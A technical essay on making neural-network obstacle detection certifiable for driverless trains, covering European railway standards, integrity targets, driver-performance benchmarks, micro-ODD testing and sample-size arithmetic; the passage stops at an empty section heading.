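# Making machine-learning perception certifiable in railways: measures for the ML component and for the whole perception system

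## What the perception system must do and why railway standards do not fit neural networks

On open track, meaning an ordinary railway line, people can walk onto the rails, cars use level crossings and trees come down in storms, so safety depends partly on the driver's eyesight. To replace the driver, engineers fit the train with cameras and other sensors, and with software that reports what lies on or beside the track. That software commonly relies on machine learning (ML), especially neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's output matches the labels on a large set of example images.

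An ML component is a trained model together with its software. The perception system consists of the sensors, ML components, conventional software and anything else that contributes to the final report of whether the track is clear.

The rail industry classifies train automation by Grade of Automation (GoA). *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS of its work on driverless regional trains, describes the grades. At GoA 0 a driver drives on sight with no automation, and at GoA 1 the driver has some technical assistance, for instance with braking. At GoA 2 the train runs automatically between stops, but the driver starts it and operates the doors. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant operates the doors and can take over the driving. At GoA 4 the train runs without staff on board, though a control centre can intervene. The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 is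 the one that matters for perception, because up to GoA 2 a driver in the cab still watches the line.

### What the driver's eyes do

From GoA 3 upwards, on-board systems have to take over all of the driver's tasks. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list obstacle monitoring as a core function. The system must detect obstacles on the track and choose a response that suits the kind of obstacle. On lines with conventional signalling, it must also interpret trackside signals and signs, and it may have to determine the train's position and which route it is on.

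Thomas and Conrad list three typical safety goals. The system shall recognise potentially dangerous objects in the clearance envelope, the space that must be clear for a train to pass. It shall recognise people who unintentionally enter that envelope or the strip beside it where the train's suction could pull them in. It shall also avoid unjustified emergency braking. This last goal conflicts with the other two, because making a detector more sensitive can reduce missed obstacles but usually causes more false alarms, where the train brakes for nothing.

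Some classification errors matter far more than others. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, gives a simplified example from the viewpoint of the French national safety authority, EPSF. A detector sorts the scene ahead into six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, but goes up to the maximum permitted speed for smoke. Labelling a person as a tree is therefore harmless, because the train still brakes, whereas labelling a person as smoke makes the train accelerate towards them. An overall accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, so the safety demonstration in this example needs separate accuracy figures for whether an obstacle is there and whether it is smoke.

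Fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe and the VAL in Lille. Boucault and colleagues point out that their operators had to equip both the track and the vehicles so that the two could communicate, whereas an autonomous train is meant to run on existing lines without modification. Metros also operate in a protected environment, so Thomas and Conrad accept only selected metro safety objectives as transferable. Because barriers keep obstacles off the track, a metro's safety record is not evidence of how often software would miss a person on an unfenced line.

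How far ahead the system has to detect that person follows from the brakes. Take a train at 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, and assume a steady deceleration of 0.7 m/s², roughly a tenth of what a car manages on dry asphalt. The stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 33.3² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 794 m,

so about 800 m, and the train takes some 48 seconds to cover it. Every second that passes before the brakes bite adds another 33 m. Distance grows with the square of speed: the same train needs about 350 m from 80 km/h and about 1,400 m from 160 km/h. Late detection helps less than one might expect. If the system reports the obstacle at 400 m, half the required distance, the train still hits it at about 85 km/h.

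An adult 1.8 m tall spans an angle of 0.13 degrees at 800 m. A camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels would render that person eight or nine pixels high, possibly in rain or against a dark embankment. Writing explicit rules that detect such a small shape without flagging the many harmless ones like it has proved very hard, so developers turn to neural networks.

### How a driverless train gets approved in Europe

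The procedure starts from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which lays down a common safety method for anyone who wants to make a technical, operational or organisational change to the railway. This "proposer" may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer. The proposer first judges whether the change is significant for safety, as removing the driver from the cab almost certainly is. If the change is not significant, a documented justification is enough. If it is, the proposer must identify the hazards, keep a record of them and show that the risk from each is acceptable. An independent assessment body then examines the evidence and gives its conclusions in a safety assessment report. This body may be internal if it meets the regulation's criteria.

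The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways, alone or in combination.

One option is to apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when engineers apply it correctly. Thomas and Conrad find no universally accepted rules for safety-critical ML in the railway or in any other industry, although some existing railway rules could support part of a safety case. Another option is to compare the system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use. The metro cannot serve as the reference for the reasons above. Industry is discussing using the human driver instead, but researchers have not yet established how reliably drivers notice obstacles.

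That leaves explicit risk estimation, where analysts estimate how often a hazard will lead to harm and how bad the harm will be. The European Commission describes this as the frequent choice for complex or innovative changes. It is awkward for ML, however, because it requires a credible failure frequency for the perception system.

Engineers state such frequencies in two forms. A tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous failure per operating hour. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a function fails when it is needed, which here is the chance that the system misses an obstacle that is present. The frequency of obstacles connects the two. If, to use invented numbers, a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 operating hours and its detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, the train runs at an undetected obstacle once in a million hours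 on average. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, the same detector would give a hazard rate ten times as high. Analysts have derived different targets for obstacle detection, partly because they make different assumptions about factors such as obstacle frequency.

The tolerable rate determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function and how often it may fail dangerously. The level below SIL 1 is called "basic integrity".

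Three European standards set out the engineering work these grades require. EN 50126 covers the system as a whole. Its users identify hazards, decide how much risk reduction they need, choose an architecture and allocate integrity levels to the parts. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling and sets out the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS drew their safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. EN 50716, which the European standards body CENELEC published as *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It supersedes EN 50128 and EN 50657, and national bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

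EN 50716 also defines an assessor, who judges whether the software meets its requirements and is fit for its purpose. CENELEC warns against confusing this role with the assessors in other standards, but the job is broadly the same in all of them. Someone who did not build the system examines the argument for it before approval.

The final authorisation covers a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation. Boucault and colleagues stress that no authority will separately authorise a piece of equipment that contains an ML algorithm. An ML component therefore has to be justified by how the rest of the train uses its output. This is a disadvantage for a supplier who wants to sell a ready-approved detector, but it also helps, because the rest of the train can compensate for some of the detector's errors.

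### Why the software standard and neural networks do not match

Software does not wear out, so its faults are design mistakes. CENELEC concedes in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody knows how to prove the absence of such faults in reasonably complex safety-related software. The standard therefore regulates how people develop software, on the reasoning that disciplined work leaves fewer mistakes. Its tables grade techniques for each integrity level, from mandatory through highly recommended and recommended to not recommended. Four entries in these tables show why the standard does not fit neural networks.

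| Technique in EN 50716 | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | recommended | highly recommended | mandatory |
| Tests that cover every branch of the code | no recommendation | recommended | highly recommended |
| Design reviews, as part of static analysis | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended |

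A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but must write down the rationale in the quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. The practical difference is that the assessor must accept an approved combination of techniques as valid, but can choose whether to accept an unapproved set that the developer can justify. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), would add guidance on ML without new technical requirements.

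These entries reflect a difference in where a program's behaviour comes from. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group that included the French railway SNCF, states that instructions essentially determine the behaviour of classical algorithms, while data essentially determine that of ML components. A conventional program will give the right result if its rules are complete and correctly coded, but a neural network can give wrong answers even when its code has no errors.

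A network that must separate signals showing "proceed" from all others can fail for reasons that a programmer looking for bugs would not find. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between the two groups. The training images may leave out situations that occur on the line. The training algorithm may settle on weights that no small adjustment improves, although much better ones exist. Delseny and colleagues call these approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

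In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) found three issues with applying DO-178C, the aviation software standard, to machine learning: traceability, coverage and verification. Thomas and Conrad extended this analysis to railways.

Traceability means an unbroken chain from each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. For a conventional requirement such as "apply the brake when the train exceeds the permitted speed by more than 5 km/h", an assessor can point to the few lines of code that make the comparison. A neural network with 20 million weights has no identifiable group of weights for a requirement such as "detect a person crouching between the rails at dusk". Many of the weights that help to detect the crouching person also help to detect cyclists and lorries, so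 retraining the network to detect the person better may change its behaviour on the others. Dmitriev and colleagues regard mapping weights to functions as practically impossible, which means that the standard's traceability objectives cannot be met in practice.

Testers must show that their tests exercise every requirement and the structure of the code. Requirements coverage fails along with traceability, because a neural network's detailed requirements exist only implicitly in its weights. Structural coverage fails because it becomes trivially easy to achieve. In the speed-limit program, a test at low speed never enters the branch that applies the brake, so coverage stays below 100% and the tester knows that something remains to be tried. The code of a neural network, however, is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every image. One photograph of empty track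 can execute practically all of it without providing any evidence that the network detects people on the track. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

Verification here includes people reading what others have written. If a programmer codes the braking formula from above and forgets to convert km/h into m/s, the program returns a stopping distance of about 10,300 m for a train that needs 800 m, and a colleague who reads the line will probably notice. But if one weight in a network is 0.0137 and should be 0.0173, no reviewer can tell, because a weight has no meaning apart from the millions of others around it. The network can still be tested with data sets, so Thomas and Conrad count the verification objectives as at least partly achievable.

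The three issues are more serious for more safety-critical software. For Level D, the second lowest of DO-178C's five software levels, Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that an ML developer can meet every objective, because the objectives that the network would violate do not apply at that level. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), a follow-up on the next level up, describes the incompatibilities as preventing approval under current standards and looks to the architecture around the network to address them. EN 50716 has a similar step between basic integrity and SIL 1, but aviation levels do not translate directly into railway ones, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

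CENELEC's annex on ML raises concerns that the three issues do not fully cover. Training data must contain enough cases that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice, and there is no settled way to show this. ML is attractive chiefly because it generalises to situations nobody specified, but this also leaves the validator without a specification to check against. Because a network relies on statistical correlations, a small change in an image can change how the network classifies it. In 2023, CENELEC concluded that one could not yet be confident of solving these problems, even with techniques then under development.

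EPSF is also concerned about what happens after approval. Boucault and colleagues note that a detector may become less accurate because a sensor ages, the windscreen in front of the camera has a different tint, or an infrastructure manager introduces a new housing for signal lights. They want monitoring to catch this. They also want investigators to be able to reproduce what the software did before an accident, which requires the same version of the network and a recording of its input. They leave open whether developers must freeze all learning before the train enters service.

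### Remedies inside the ML component and around it

Thomas and Conrad sort the possible measures into two levels, the ML component and the whole perception system. Measures for the ML component aim to recover some of what the standard requires. The main proposal at this level concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of track, weather, light, speed and objects in which the system is meant to work. Thomas and Conrad propose dividing it into many small parts called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirement and tests. This would restore some traceability and let testers show that the requirements are covered. Structural coverage remains unsolved because there is no generally accepted way to measure it for a neural network.

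With such measures and good control of the training data, Thomas and Conrad think an ML component might reach something like basic integrity, or perhaps an initial level of safety integrity beyond it. This is an informed estimate by two engineers, without a trial behind it. If it is roughly right, the component alone falls short of what most safety-critical uses demand, and the perception system as a whole has to make up the difference. For that level they name five measures, the last of which is a way of testing and adds no equipment to the train:

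- Developers combine ML components with conventional software, for instance in a doer-checker pair where reviewable code examines the network's output.
- Several dissimilar ML components work in parallel, and a voter combines their results into one output.
- A runtime monitor checks the ML component during operation, for example for images unlike those in the training data.
- The system compares detections with information of a different kind, such as maps, satellite positioning and odometry (distance measured on board).
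- Engineers test extensively in simulation by "fuzzing" existing scenarios, which means varying them automatically in search of failures.

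## How reliable obstacle detection has to be

The less often the system may miss an obstacle, the more these measures have to achieve. Analysts have proposed three targets that look incompatible: a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a range of integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, and a miss rate of 1% of obstacles. Much of the disagreement depends on how often trains encounter obstacles, which is needed to convert between an hourly rate and a miss rate.

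### Where the targets come from

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets the strictest figure, a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a missed obstacle, for a GoA 4 freight train running at up to 120 km/h. The paper associates this rate with SIL 3. It takes the figure from an earlier analysis by Rangra and colleagues and justifies it on the grounds that a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. This reasoning considers the people on the train but not a person on the track, whose risk doesn't depend on what the train carries.

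In support, Gleirscher and colleagues cite ATO-RISK, a project that the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF) funded to derive risk acceptance criteria for automated trains. They report that ATO-RISK also treats SIL 3 as the strictest level for obstacle detection and describes conditions in which a lower level might be enough. Thomas and Conrad summarise the project's report, which Braband and colleagues published in 2023, as assigning SIL 1 to SIL 3 to selected driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is therefore the strict end of the ATO-RISK range. Each level down allows ten times the hazard rate, so SIL 1 corresponds to about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

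ATO-RISK used a "risk score matrix" from a German preliminary standard. The analyst assigns the possible accident to a severity class, accounts for barriers that make the accident rarer or less harmful, and reads the tolerable hazard rate from the matrix.

safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train, chose a different method. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the testing company TÜV Rheinland on its part in the project, explains why. The matrix has little standing in European standards so far, and its barriers are hard to apply to machine learning. One way to earn credit for a barrier is to test the equipment periodically, which catches a relay that has failed since the last test. But a network that misses crouching people missed them on its first day in service and will go on missing them after every inspection.

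The project used an event tree instead. An event tree starts from an event, here an obstacle on the track, and branches at each point where things can go well or badly: whether the system detects the obstacle, whether the train can still stop, and whether a person on the track gets out of the way. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the probabilities along the path that leads to harm. A PFD can serve as the probability at the detection branch.

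safe.trAIn settled on a PFD of 1%. Thomas and Conrad, who report the figure, attribute it to further considerations that extend the work of Braband and colleagues, but give no calculation. Röhrig lists the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds among the points where the project's safety argument was not yet convincing. It is odd, at any rate, that the passenger train has a target that looks so much looser than the freight train's, when the freight target rests on the claim that passenger trains put more people at risk.

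### How the encounter rate decides the target

The conversion between the two kinds of target is a multiplication:

hazard rate = dangerous encounters per hour × PFD.

With a PFD of 1%, the hazard rate stays within 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the train meets a dangerous obstacle at most once in 100,000 operating hours, or about once in eleven years of continuous operation. If the train meets two such obstacles a day, the hazard rate is 2/24 × 0.01, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than 8,000 times the target.

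Real encounter rates are hard to find because railways record collisions but seldom near misses. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) provide enough data for a rough estimate in *Analysing Railway Accidents*. A large European operator gave them its list of 921 accidents in one region from January 2022 to January 2024. The region has about 700 train trips a day, and they assume that a trip lasts an hour and a half. That gives some 800,000 train hours, or one accident in about 870 hours. They also state that the three most frequent kinds of accident, hitting a wild animal, a person or a tree, each happen to a train about once every one to two years. If a train makes five trips a day, as they assume, it hits a person on the track very roughly once in 4,000 running hours.

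| Dangerous encounters | Hazard rate at 1% PFD | PFD needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 100 |
| Once in 4,000 hours (people on the track, rough estimate) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 in 2,500 |
| Once in 870 hours (all accidents on the list) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 11,500 |
| Twice a day | 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1 in 830,000 |

The required PFD differs by a factor of more than 8,000 between the top and bottom rows, although the tolerable hazard rate is the same in every row. At the estimated rate for people on the track, a 1% PFD falls within the range that ATO-RISK considered, between SIL 1 and SIL 3, but is 25 times the SIL 3 figure.

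These estimates could be too high or too low. The list omits every obstacle that a driver avoided, so true encounters were more frequent. But it includes thrown stones and branches in the overhead line, which a system watching the track may not have to detect, and people who stepped out so close to the train that no detector could have helped. Gleirscher and colleagues define the hazard as the system reporting no obstacle while one is present, so a person who steps out at the last moment still counts. An analyst who counts only the cases where detection would have prevented harm gets a lower encounter rate from the same data, and hence a more lenient PFD.

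The hazard rate depends on how often people cross the rails as well as on how often the system misses them. An operator can therefore lower it by fencing a stretch where people take short cuts, just as a developer can by halving the number of misses. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) approved for one line may be inadequate on another where people cross more often.

### What human drivers achieve

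Comparing the machine with the driver it replaces avoids the problem of an uncertain encounter rate, since both would meet the same obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that European law allows this. The common safety method requires a reference system to have similar but not necessarily identical functions and interfaces, and they report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the eye. The developer of a system that perceives the scene differently could not use this simple comparison. They would have to show at least the same level of safety in another way, and would still need to know how well drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji work at the DZSF, which belongs to Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but they state that their article is not official guidance.

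A common shortcut is to assume that drivers make 10⁻³ errors per hour. Thomas and Conrad call this assumption simplistic and warn that it leads to comparatively demanding targets. The unit is also a problem, because a human error probability normally means the share of attempts at a task that go wrong. If drivers miss one obstacle in a thousand, a machine that matches them must have a miss rate one-tenth of safe.trAIn's 1% target. If 10⁻³ is an hourly rate of collisions, it is close to the rate at which trains already hit things in the region Lahneche and colleagues studied, so a train with no obstacle detection might nearly meet it.

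Lahneche and colleagues tried to measure how many obstacles drivers avoid hitting. The accident list does not include avoided obstacles, so they inferred the number by comparing accidents in good and bad visibility. They assumed that a driver never stops in time at night, when the headlights reach only 100 to 150 m, or in a curve, where something may block the view. Every obstacle in these conditions then becomes a recorded accident, and the accident rate equals the obstacle rate. If obstacles are equally frequent in good visibility, any reduction in the accident rate there is due to drivers stopping in time.

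Of the 921 accidents, 611 had a usable location. By their estimate, trains cover 41.55% of their distance in daylight on straight track, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. Since drivers by assumption avoid nothing in the other conditions, the share over all conditions is 28% of 41.55%, or about 12%.

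The interval covers only the sampling error in the accident shares, and the assumptions behind the estimate could move it further. Lahneche and colleagues treated track as curved if its radius was below 10 km, which includes very gentle curves. On a curve with a 10 km radius, a straight line of sight 800 m long departs from the track by at most 8 m, so in open country the driver would still see an obstacle. Drivers then avoid some collisions that the method assumes are unavoidable, and the true figure is higher than 28%. The accident data weakly support this. Relative to traffic, accidents are most frequent in curves at night, followed by straight track at night and then curves by day, though these differences are within the sampling error. Treating only night-time curves as blind raises the estimate to about 35%.

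The assumption that obstacles are equally frequent in all conditions could bias the result in either direction. People probably walk on the tracks more by day, which would make drivers look worse than they are, while deer that move at night would make drivers look better. The data also mix trains and lines of different speeds. Four of the six authors work at Futurail, a Munich company that develops driverless-train technology and would benefit from a low benchmark. The authors do acknowledge most of these limitations and call for further studies to check their assumptions.

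Measurements of how far drivers can see support the same conclusion. Tagiew and Balaji collected published detection distances. In German field trials, the median was 240 m for a person, 400 m for a person in a safety jacket and less than 60 m for either at night. Russian trials gave a mean of 323 m for an adult-sized target and 186 m for a child-sized one. At the braking rate of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, a driver who sees a person at 240 m can stop in time only if the train is travelling at about 66 km/h or less. At 120 km/h, the train would hit the person at about 100 km/h even if the driver reacted instantly.

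For the same reason, the 12% is not comparable with safe.trAIn's 1%. Lahneche and colleagues counted collisions avoided, whereas a PFD measures how often obstacles are missed. A driver who sees someone at 240 m and brakes at once has detected the obstacle, even if the train does not stop in time, so the 12% does not mean that drivers miss 88% of obstacles. Comparing a driver with a detector requires the driver's own miss rate at a stated distance.

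The DZSF's ATO-Sense project came close to measuring how often train drivers miss obstacles. Researchers put 43 qualified drivers in two train simulators and asked them to sound the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm wide, which appeared about 800 m ahead. The cleaned data set contains 711 recorded decisions with reaction times and distances, at 40, 100 and 160 km/h. But Tagiew and Balaji note that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. They suggest deriving it from the raw data or running more experiments. Even then, the result would probably overstate how reliably drivers detect obstacles in normal service, because the participants knew that cubes were coming and on some routes met eight in half an hour, while a driver in service may go months without seeing anything on the track.

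A German working group has been turning such findings into DIN SPEC 91516, a specification that uses human performance as a basis for setting requirements for AI in automated trains. Tagiew and Balaji cite it for the consensus about cameras and for the view that object detection and obstacle categorisation are the central functions in monitoring the track. It was still awaiting publication when they wrote in April 2025. They want it to become a full standard, with targets based partly on the simulator data. A developer could then cite an agreed figure for driver performance instead of defending its own estimate to each assessor.

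### Whether matching the driver is enough

Lahneche and colleagues conclude that expectations of autonomous trains should be reasonable, given that drivers cannot avoid every collision. Thomas and Conrad also think the results are a reason to re-examine the driver as a reference.

The target miss rate matters for machine learning because it determines how much testing a detector needs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles, a tester needs about 300 independent and representative encounters with no misses. For a limit of one miss in 11,500, the number rises to about 35,000, and for one in 830,000, to about 2.5 million. A project can stage or record a few hundred encounters, but it would struggle to collect millions, and a network that never fails in millions of varied scenes may not exist. A target near 1% therefore makes a safety case conceivable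 with current methods.

One argument for a stricter target is that the obstacle detector replaces the driver completely. Röhrig points out that far more therefore depends on it than on driver assistance in cars, so the acceptance criteria for driver assistance do not carry over. Even when drivers brake too late to avoid a collision, they lower the speed at impact and with it the risk of derailment. Lahneche and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, which their 12% does not include.

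A more serious difficulty is that a machine may match a driver's overall performance but fail in different situations. Drivers mostly fail at night, in curves and at long range, for reasons people readily understand. A neural network might detect someone at 500 m in the dark and then miss a person in an unusual posture at 100 m in full daylight. After even one such miss, an investigator would hardly be satisfied to hear that the system avoids more collisions overall than drivers do.

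There is little evidence on what people would accept. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews with eight people with experience of Britain's railways, who showed little desire to remove drivers but welcomed technology that would help drivers read signals and signs. Some of the administrative staff doubted that safety is a fixed, achievable goal. The interviewees were recruited through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, so their wariness is hardly surprising, and no passengers were interviewed. Still, a supplier using accident statistics to argue for a system would have to persuade people who do not think of safety as a number.

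Lahneche and colleagues recommend high-integrity detection of collisions and, at longer range, obstacle detection that is at least as good as a driver's. This may be a workable compromise, because the driver's record then sets the standard only at distances where drivers often fail, and the developer cannot use it to excuse a miss at close range in good light.

### The limit on needless braking

None of these targets limits false alarms, although avoiding needless braking is also a safety goal. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Frequent stops also make the railway less reliable, and one of the union safety staff interviewed by Hunter and colleagues argued that closing a line also carries risk, because people who cannot take the train drive instead.

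False alarms add up quickly because the system checks for obstacles many times a second. If it processed ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million, it would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of operation. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, with some 1,050 train hours a day, that rate would cause about 38 needless emergency stops a day, compared with little more than one recorded accident.

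Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several consecutive images to agree before the train brakes. Waiting for three images delays braking by at most 0.3 seconds, or 10 m at 120 km/h, and removes errors that last for a single image. It does not help when the cause persists, such as a shadow that looks like a person from every angle as the train approaches. Only a less sensitive detector would suppress those alarms, but it would also miss more people. A PFD target means little without a limit on false alarms, because a detector that reported an obstacle in every image would meet any target.

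## Splitting the operating domain into small testable parts

A requirement such as "detect people on the track wherever the train runs" is hard to test. It does not specify how many night images to collect, and a good average result over all images can hide conditions in which the network fails. Micro-ODDs would separate these conditions into small cells, for example "adult, 200 to 400 m ahead, straight track, rain, dusk".

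Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed micro-ODDs for setting the distance that a self-driving car should keep from the car in front. A distance that is safe on an icy hill is far too long on a flat, dry road, so a car that always kept it would be impractical. They therefore divided the operating conditions into micro-ODDs so that engineers could prove a suitable distance safe for each one. Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, applied the idea to perception. They break an acceptable risk down into numerical targets for individual neural networks, split the possible inputs into micro-ODDs and test the networks against the targets in each one. Because full test coverage is not feasible, they put more effort into the micro-ODDs with higher risk.

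Thomas and Conrad worked out what this could do for a railway safety case. CertML, a project on certifiable machine learning that Germany's research ministry funded from 2022 to 2025, partly supported their work. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Developers describe the ODD in detail as a collection of micro-ODDs.
2. They write a requirement for each cell, and can add example images with the correct output.
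3. They check that the training data represent the cell properly.
4. They test the network on the cell.
5. They use explanation methods, which show what inside a network contributes to its output, to find the parts of the network that fulfil the requirement.

Thomas and Conrad describe the procedure without taking a network through it.

### What the cells do for traceability and testing

Engineers can trace a requirement such as "process ten images a second" in the usual way, because it concerns the computer and the conventional code around the network. They cannot trace a perception requirement into the network's weights, but the cells add a level between the general requirement and the network. An assessor can start from "detect people on the track", go to the cell for adults at dusk in the rain, and then to the training images and test results for that cell.

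Thomas and Conrad want to use explanation methods to continue the splitting. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a technique that could help. A small second network takes the outputs of neurons near the end of the main network and is trained to detect whether the image has a specified property, such as "someone is crouching between the rails". If it detects the property correctly, those neurons carry the information, but the main network may still not use it to determine whether the track is clear. Other methods look for human concepts, such as "leg" or "wheel", in the activity of a whole layer. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022) combines such concept embeddings with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

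To show that the network uses certain neurons to detect crouching people, a developer could suppress them and check whether detection gets worse in that cell and stays the same in the others. Detection would usually get worse in other cells too, because detecting other objects depends on many of the same weights. The developer would also have to establish every link again after retraining. In conventional software, reviewers can also trace code back to requirements, and they become suspicious of a line that no requirement explains. Explanation methods offer no comparable check for surplus behaviour in a network. Thomas and Conrad claim only a partial solution, which depends on methods that nobody has yet shown to work for hundreds of cells at once.

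Requirements coverage benefits more, because a tester with a list of cells can state how many have enough tests and which have none. Human reviewers still cannot check the weights, but a railway engineer reading the list may well notice that no cell covers a person lying down, or that the requirement for fog assumes an unrealistic range.

### Neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage

Micro-ODDs do not help with structural coverage, which can reveal unintended behaviour in conventional software. Researchers have tried to adapt it to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. The simplest form of neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

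*NPC* (2022) explains that the threshold version is too easy to satisfy because a handful of inputs can reach very high coverage. A finer version divides each neuron's output range into intervals and requires the tests to hit every interval, but this takes a huge number of inputs. In both versions, it is unclear how activating a neuron relates to the network's decisions.

Two studies checked whether neuron coverage is related to how well a network behaves or how many faults a test finds, as it should be if it measures how thorough the test is. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which Thomas and Conrad cite, compared coverage with robustness, meaning how much an image can change before the network's answer does. On two standard collections of small images, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one robustness score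 (−0.16 to −0.29), so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) looked at faults directly in 210 configurations, covering seven coverage criteria, six combinations of model and data set, and five test-set sizes. Its results added to the doubts about using coverage to guide testing.

Later work has produced more criteria but has not settled the matter. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes separate criteria for several types of network. NLC, one of the more carefully designed criteria, was meant to satisfy eight explicit requirements. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that it breaks rules more basic than these, namely that adding a test should never lower the coverage and that running the same tests in a different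 order should not change it. An assessor could hardly accept a score that a developer might improve by deleting tests. In aviation, the University of Stuttgart's CoVerNet project is pursuing "behavioral coverage", which aims to measure how thoroughly tests have explored a network's possible decisions.

### How many samples the cells need

Suppose a developer distinguishes five kinds of weather, four of lighting, three track layouts, four types of object and three ranges of distance. This coarse division already gives

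5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 cells.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, treats a test in its simplest form as a Bernoulli experiment, which either passes or fails, with a fixed probability of failure. If the network misses a share p of the obstacles in a cell, it gets through n independent samples without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%, the developer needs enough error-free samples to bring this probability down to 5% for a network that misses exactly 1%:

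0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 samples per cell. The last row of the table below uses the miss rate needed to meet the strict hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, assuming a train meets a person on the track once in 4,000 hours.

| Highest accepted miss rate | Error-free samples per cell | Samples for 720 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 215,280 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,156,400 |
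| 1 in 2,500 | 7,488 | 5,391,360 |

A claim about the average miss rate over the whole ODD would need only 299 representative samples. But if all cells were equally common, a network could miss every obstacle in seven of them and none elsewhere, and its average miss rate would still be below 1%. Finding such cells takes the other 215,000 samples.

Even this number is an underestimate. With 95% confidence per cell, a network just over the limit in all 720 cells would still pass by chance in about one in 20, or 36 cells. To keep the chance of even one such pass below 5%, the developer would need 953 samples per cell, or about 686,000 in all.

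Good networks can also fail this test. A network that misses only 0.1% of obstacles, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of getting through 299 samples without a miss, so it would fail in roughly 190 of the 720 cells. The developer cannot repeat the test until the network passes, because that would make the result statistically meaningless. A plan that allows one miss from the outset needs 473 samples per cell. If the developer retrains the network to fix a weak cell, the weights change, and strictly speaking the evidence for the other 719 cells no longer applies.

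Schleiß and colleagues' risk-based approach can reduce the number of samples needed. A cell in which a miss does little harm might have a limit of 3%, which takes only 99 error-free samples. The developer could also exclude a troublesome cell from the ODD, or have the train slow down there. Koopman and colleagues point out that any such scheme requires the vehicle to identify which micro-ODD it is in. For example, a train that may run at full speed in light fog but not in dense fog needs a reliable way to tell the two apart.

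### What the public railway datasets contain

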